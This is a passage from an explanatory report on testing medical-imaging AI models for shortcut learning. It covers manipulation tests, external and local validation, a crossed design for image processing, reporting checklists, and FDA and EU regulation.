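Patient traits such as sex and age are even harder to test. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways in which sex can affect a chest X-ray, including torso shape, organ size and how the disease presents. Changing all of them is a different test from changing only breast tissue. A model could in theory be made invariant to some of these effects but not others, but this requires a correct and complete account of the causes, and Petersen and colleagues knew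 of no medical imaging study that had done it.

Developers sometimes try to avoid this choice by removing all information about an attribute from the model's internal representation. This is a different requirement from counterfactual invariance, and a patient's score could still change if the attribute did. It also forces scores to have the same distribution in every group, even when one group has more disease. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* how this limits accuracy. If 30% of one group and 10% of another are ill, and a model flags the same share of both, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

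Parikh and colleagues tested the approach on CheXpert images after removing half of the women with the disease, so that prevalence differed by sex. For fluid in the lungs, the strongest version of one method lowered a probe's AUROC for sex from 0.98 to 0.62, while the diagnostic AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. But predicted risks became less trustworthy, because the gap between average predicted risk and the actual rate now differed between the sexes by 10 percentage points, up from 1.

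Matching the representations separately among ill and healthy patients limited that difference to 7 points in the same experiment. This method allows for different prevalence between groups, but it can still erase real differences in severity. If men with a disease tend to have it more severely than women with it, the matching makes the model represent severe disease in a man the same way as milder disease in a woman.

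When a cue is partly clinical, the investigator can isolate the part with no medical meaning and require the output to stay within the margin when only that part changes. For the clinically meaningful part, clinicians can state in advance what direction and size of change would be reasonable. A model that ignored a patient's age would pass a strict invariance test, but it might be worse at diagnosing a disease whose signs resemble normal ageing.

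## Using manipulation tests and external validation together

A manipulation test measures a model's reliance on one cue, while external validation measures its performance on another hospital's patients. Investigators can't infer either result from the other, because a shortcut can still work at a new hospital, and a model that ignores the cue can fail there for other reasons.

### Reading the two results

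Before testing, investigators should decide the largest drop in performance they will accept at the new hospital, just as they choose an equivalence margin for the cue. In the table below, external performance "held" if the data rule out a drop larger than that limit, and the model "passed" if the data rule out a change in its output larger than the equivalence margin. A study too small to settle either question doesn't belong in any of the four rows.

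| External performance | Manipulation test | Best reading | Rival explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Passed | The model works on these patients and does not rely on the tested cue | It relies on an untested cue that both hospitals share, or the edit was too weak | Test other cues, then try the model at the hospital that will use it |
| Held | Failed | The model uses a shortcut that still works at the new hospital | The edit left an artefact or altered the signs of disease | Repeat with sham edits, and measure performance where the cue and the disease don't go together |
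| Fell | Passed | Something other than the tested cue caused the drop | The cue takes a form at the new hospital that the test did not cover | Compare the patients and labels, and test more cues |
| Fell | Failed | A shortcut caused at least part of the drop | The model is fragile, or the new patients are harder to diagnose | Check the direction of the score changes, and run a crossed design |

A hospital may be tempted to ignore a failed manipulation test if external performance held. Suppose a pneumonia model flags 88 of 100 ill patients at the new hospital and clears 88 of 100 healthy ones. Investigators then separate the patients by whether their X-rays look as if they came from a portable machine:

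| Patients | Portable look | Other X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 76 of 80 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The overall figures are good only because most of the ill patients have the portable look and most of the healthy ones don't. The model misses 40% of the ill patients without that look. If the hospital started using portable machines for everyone and the model still flagged 40% of healthy patients with the portable look, specificity would fall from 88% to 60%.

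This breakdown doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because patients who need a portable machine may have more advanced pneumonia, or other illnesses that resemble it. A manipulation test rules out these differences between patients as the explanation, but it doesn't show how many patients at this hospital get the wrong result, so the breakdown is still needed.

If performance fell in external validation but the model passed the manipulation test, investigators should rule out only the cue they tested. A model that passes a test of position markers may still fail at another hospital because it relies on a site cue elsewhere in the image.

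### A crossed design

When performance falls at a new hospital, a *crossed design* can show how much of the drop comes from the way that hospital processes its images. Suppose developers train a pneumonia model at hospital A. Its AUROC is 0.90 on new patients at A and 0.78 at hospital B. The two hospitals use different software to turn the detector's readings into pictures, but both have kept the readings. Investigators can therefore process every patient's image in both ways and run the same finished model on all the versions:

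| Patients | Processed A's way | Processed B's way |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hospital B | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Switching from A's processing to B's lowers the AUROC by 0.10 for both hospitals' patients (from 0.90 to 0.80 for A's and from 0.88 to 0.78 for B's). Switching from A's patients to B's lowers it by 0.02 with either kind of processing. Processing therefore accounts for 0.10 of the total drop of 0.12, and patients account for the other 0.02. Here "patients" covers everything that reprocessing can't change, including the X-ray machine, the patient's position, the severity of disease and the way each hospital defines pneumonia.

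The effect of processing sometimes depends on whose images are processed. If the AUROC for B's patients processed A's way were 0.82 instead of 0.88, processing would account for 0.10 among A's patients but only 0.04 among B's. Investigators should report both figures and can also average them, which would attribute 0.07 to processing and 0.05 to patients.

The estimated effect of processing is also more precise than the estimated effect of patients, because it compares two versions of the same images rather than images of different people. With 100 ill and 100 healthy patients from each hospital, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.02 would run from about −0.05 to 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

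The crossed design doesn't show why B's processing lowers the AUROC. Each AUROC in the table comes from images that all have the same processing. If B's processing lowered every image's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. B's processing must therefore change some patients' scores more than others'.

A shortcut could have this effect. Perhaps A's portable machines leave a coarse grain that the model learned to treat as a sign of pneumonia, and B's software smooths the grain away. Fragility could have it too. B's software might make the shadows of pneumonia look unlike those in the training images, so that the model misses them even though a radiologist would not. Either could produce the same four AUROCs, but they predict different changes in the scores when investigators switch A's patients to B's processing:

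| Patients at hospital A | If the model relies on the grain | If the model misreads the shadows |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, portable machine | Scores fall | Scores fall |
| Ill, other machine | Little change | Scores fall |
| Healthy, portable machine | Scores fall | Little change |
| Healthy, other machine | Little change | Little change |

Healthy patients imaged on portable machines are especially informative because they have no pneumonia for the model to misread. If their scores fall but other healthy patients' scores don't, a shortcut is the more likely explanation. Real results may reflect both a shortcut and fragility, and fragility can also change scores in less predictable ways.

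The shortcut explanation must also account for the results on B's patients, where the model's AUROC rises by 0.10 when investigators process the images as A does. It can do so only if B's portable machines leave a similar grain and B also uses them for its sicker patients. Investigators can check both conditions in B's images and records.

They should also compare sensitivity and specificity at the model's usual threshold, since the AUROC would not reveal a uniform shift in the scores.

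Few hospitals keep raw detector readings for long, which limits this design in radiology. Pathology departments can do something similar by exchanging glass slides and scanning each one at both hospitals, though this tests the scanner and its software together.

### A testing sequence

A hospital or developer can start by working with the people who take and process the images to list suspected cues, then use the records to count how often each cue accompanies the disease. Before any testing, doctors should decide and write down which cues are nuisances and how large a change in score would matter.

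The next step is to lock the model, its threshold and its preprocessing, and run the manipulation tests on local images. These tests can come before external validation because investigators don't need a diagnosis to measure a change in output, although they need some known cases to make sure ill patients are represented. A hospital that buys software should ask the supplier for access to the model's continuous scores.

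If the model fails, the hospital usually has to return to the developer, who can retrain the model or change the finished one. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* lists methods for changing a finished model, such as removing the neurons associated with biased predictions. In either case, the developer should then repeat the earlier tests.

External validation comes next, with results reported separately for each combination of cue and disease. The rarest combination largely determines how many patients the study needs. If 5% of ill patients lack the cue, a study of 400 ill patients includes only 20 without it.

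Investigators can include more patients from the rare groups, but must then weight the results to get an overall figure. In the earlier pneumonia example, equal numbers of ill patients with and without the portable look would give a sensitivity of 77.5%. Weighting the two groups by their real shares of 80% and 20% gives the correct 88%.

If performance falls, the errors may point to a cue that nobody had listed. Investigators should test that cue on a different set of patients, because a cue chosen to fit one set of errors will tend to look important in that set.

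The hospital should test the model again after any change that could affect the model or the images. If it has kept the detector readings from a few hundred patients, it can process those readings with both the old and new versions of a scanner's software and compare the model's outputs. A new scanner is harder to test because few patients have images from both machines.

A change in routine needs a different check. If the hospital starts using portable machines for everyone, the model relies on the portable look as much as before, but that look no longer helps identify ill patients. Repeating the manipulation test would give the same result, so the hospital has to recount how often the cue accompanies the disease and measure the model's performance again.

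### Repeated local validation

Some researchers would replace external validation with repeated tests at each hospital that uses a model. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue against relying on a single successful validation, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time.

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes *recurring local validation*. A hospital first tests the model on its own past patients, then runs it in "silent mode", recording the outputs and comparing them with the patients' actual diagnoses. The hospital may use these data to adjust the model, and repeats the checks for as long as the model is in use.

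Their main example is a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patient records rather than images. Its developer, Epic, reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 based on three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then decided to adapt a new version to each site's patients.

This is a strong argument for testing a model wherever it will be used, since hospital C can't learn from hospital B's result how the model will perform on C's scanners and patients. The case for abandoning external validation is weaker, because a hospital choosing between products needs some evidence before it installs any of them, and a model that has failed at several other hospitals may not be worth a local trial.

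Like external validation, local validation can miss shortcuts, because a model that relies on a workflow cue can still do well in silent mode. Adjusting the model on local data could strengthen the shortcut, because those data contain the local association between the cue and the disease. The hospital should therefore repeat the manipulation tests after any adjustment.

Youssef and colleagues suggest that models using "operational inputs", meaning information about how a hospital delivers care, perhaps should not work equally well everywhere. By that reasoning, a hospital might accept a model that relies on the hospital's own workflow cues if it stays accurate there. This could make sense for predicting how many beds the hospital will need. It is harder to defend for diagnosis, because the doctor already knows the patient was too ill to stand and wants to know what the X-ray adds.

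The main practical objection is the amount of work. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays show the disease, staff would need about 5,000 X-rays to find 100 cases, and a radiologist would need about 83 hours to read them at one minute each. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 94%. The hospital would have to repeat much of this work for each disease and after each major change.

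Youssef and colleagues expect access to past data to become normal in healthcare, but they do not estimate these costs. Hospitals can reduce the costs by taking diagnoses from existing reports, although this leads to more labelling errors. They can also share the work with hospitals that have similar patients and equipment, or have a radiologist read every X-ray the model flags but only a random sample of the rest. Sampling makes the estimate of missed cases less precise.

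Repeating a manipulation test can take much less work than repeating local validation. Once a hospital has a set of suitable images and a checked edit, it can run a new version of the model on them without anyone making new diagnoses. It could do this after every update and reserve full local validation for larger changes and scheduled checks. The manipulation test can't replace local validation entirely because it would not detect a change in the patients or the disease.

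### How often researchers run these tests

External validation is still the exception in research on adapting foundation models to medical images. The 24.5% share that Phuntsho and colleagues reported covers studies published up to August 2026 and varies by image type. Among types with at least 20 studies, the share ranged from 17.4% for microscopy to 31.3% for endoscopy and surgical video. It was 24.8% for X-rays and mammograms and 18.1% for CT.

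The same review found evidence on robustness or generalisation in 191 of its 705 studies (27.1%). That category covers many kinds of evidence besides tests on altered images, so the share of studies with a manipulation test for a suspected nuisance cue is probably much smaller. Some researchers may also have run tests without reporting them.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) conclude that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcut learning. The 37 articles they analysed in detail were all on ways to detect or reduce shortcuts, so they can't show how common such tests are in the wider literature. The conclusion is plausible, but it is therefore less precise than the figures for external validation.

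### Reporting checklists

Journals use checklists to make sure authors describe their studies fully. The most specific for this field is CLAIM, which Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. Of its 44 items, one covers preprocessing, including normalisation and changes to a CT scan's window, and another covers how the images were acquired. Under CLAIM, authors should also describe any tests on external data or justify the lack of them.

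None of the items calls for a manipulation test. The closest is item 30, on analysing the model's "robustness or sensitivity" to "various assumptions or initial conditions". Authors could report a manipulation test there, but they could also satisfy the item by retraining the model from different starting weights, which would not show whether the model relies on a particular cue.

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies that use AI, and more than 240 people helped develop it (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has items on the devices that captured the data, the reconstruction method and how an external dataset differs from the training data. Two other items cover the severity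 of disease in patients who have it and the other diagnoses in patients who don't, which would help readers judge whether a different mix of patients explains a drop in performance.

STARD-AI doesn't call for manipulation tests either. It includes analyses of errors and algorithmic bias, but only "if undertaken". TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for prediction models in general, likewise guides authors in reporting what they did and doesn't set tests a model must pass.

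Adding an item to a checklist would not guarantee that authors followed it. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) examined 421 studies using the original 2020 version of the checklist, and the median study reported 68% of the applicable items. At least half of the studies left out an analysis of the cases the model got wrong, which might reveal a shortcut.

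### Regulators

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical imaging software before companies can sell it. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) warns that a model can learn features specific to a scanner or clinical site, and gives the example of a dataset in which one instrument produced all the images with disease. It also notes that spurious correlations are particularly hard to find when the validation data contain the same confounders as the development data.

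The FDA recommends that companies name the clinical sites that supplied their data, describe the data's limitations and show that the test data are independent, for example because they come from completely different sites. These details would help a reviewer identify possible shortcuts, and a manipulation test would add direct evidence about any suspected cue that the sites share.

The draft recommends that a company process test data only in ways that represent real use, so the company would probably have to report results on deliberately edited images separately from the main performance figures. The draft also recommends that a company using synthetic data, which would presumably include generated counterfactual images, explain how it made the data and why they suit their purpose.

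The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA's final policy on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a company submit a plan for future changes to its model with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without new applications, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. A hospital's model may therefore change without a new FDA review. A passed manipulation test applies only to the version tested, so hospitals should ask suppliers to announce every update, and companies could include repeat manipulation tests in their plans.

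The EU's AI Act stresses robustness, fairness and transparency, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. No EU rule seems to call specifically for manipulation tests, but a company could use one as part of its evidence that a model is robust.

The European rules are also changing. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments that keep the law's main provisions while making compliance easier, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments delay some requirements (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the law too demanding for high-risk systems and argues that the amendments mostly bought time.

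Companies preparing evidence for European regulators also face a revision of the EU's separate rules for medical devices. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the European Commission's reform proposal of December 2025.
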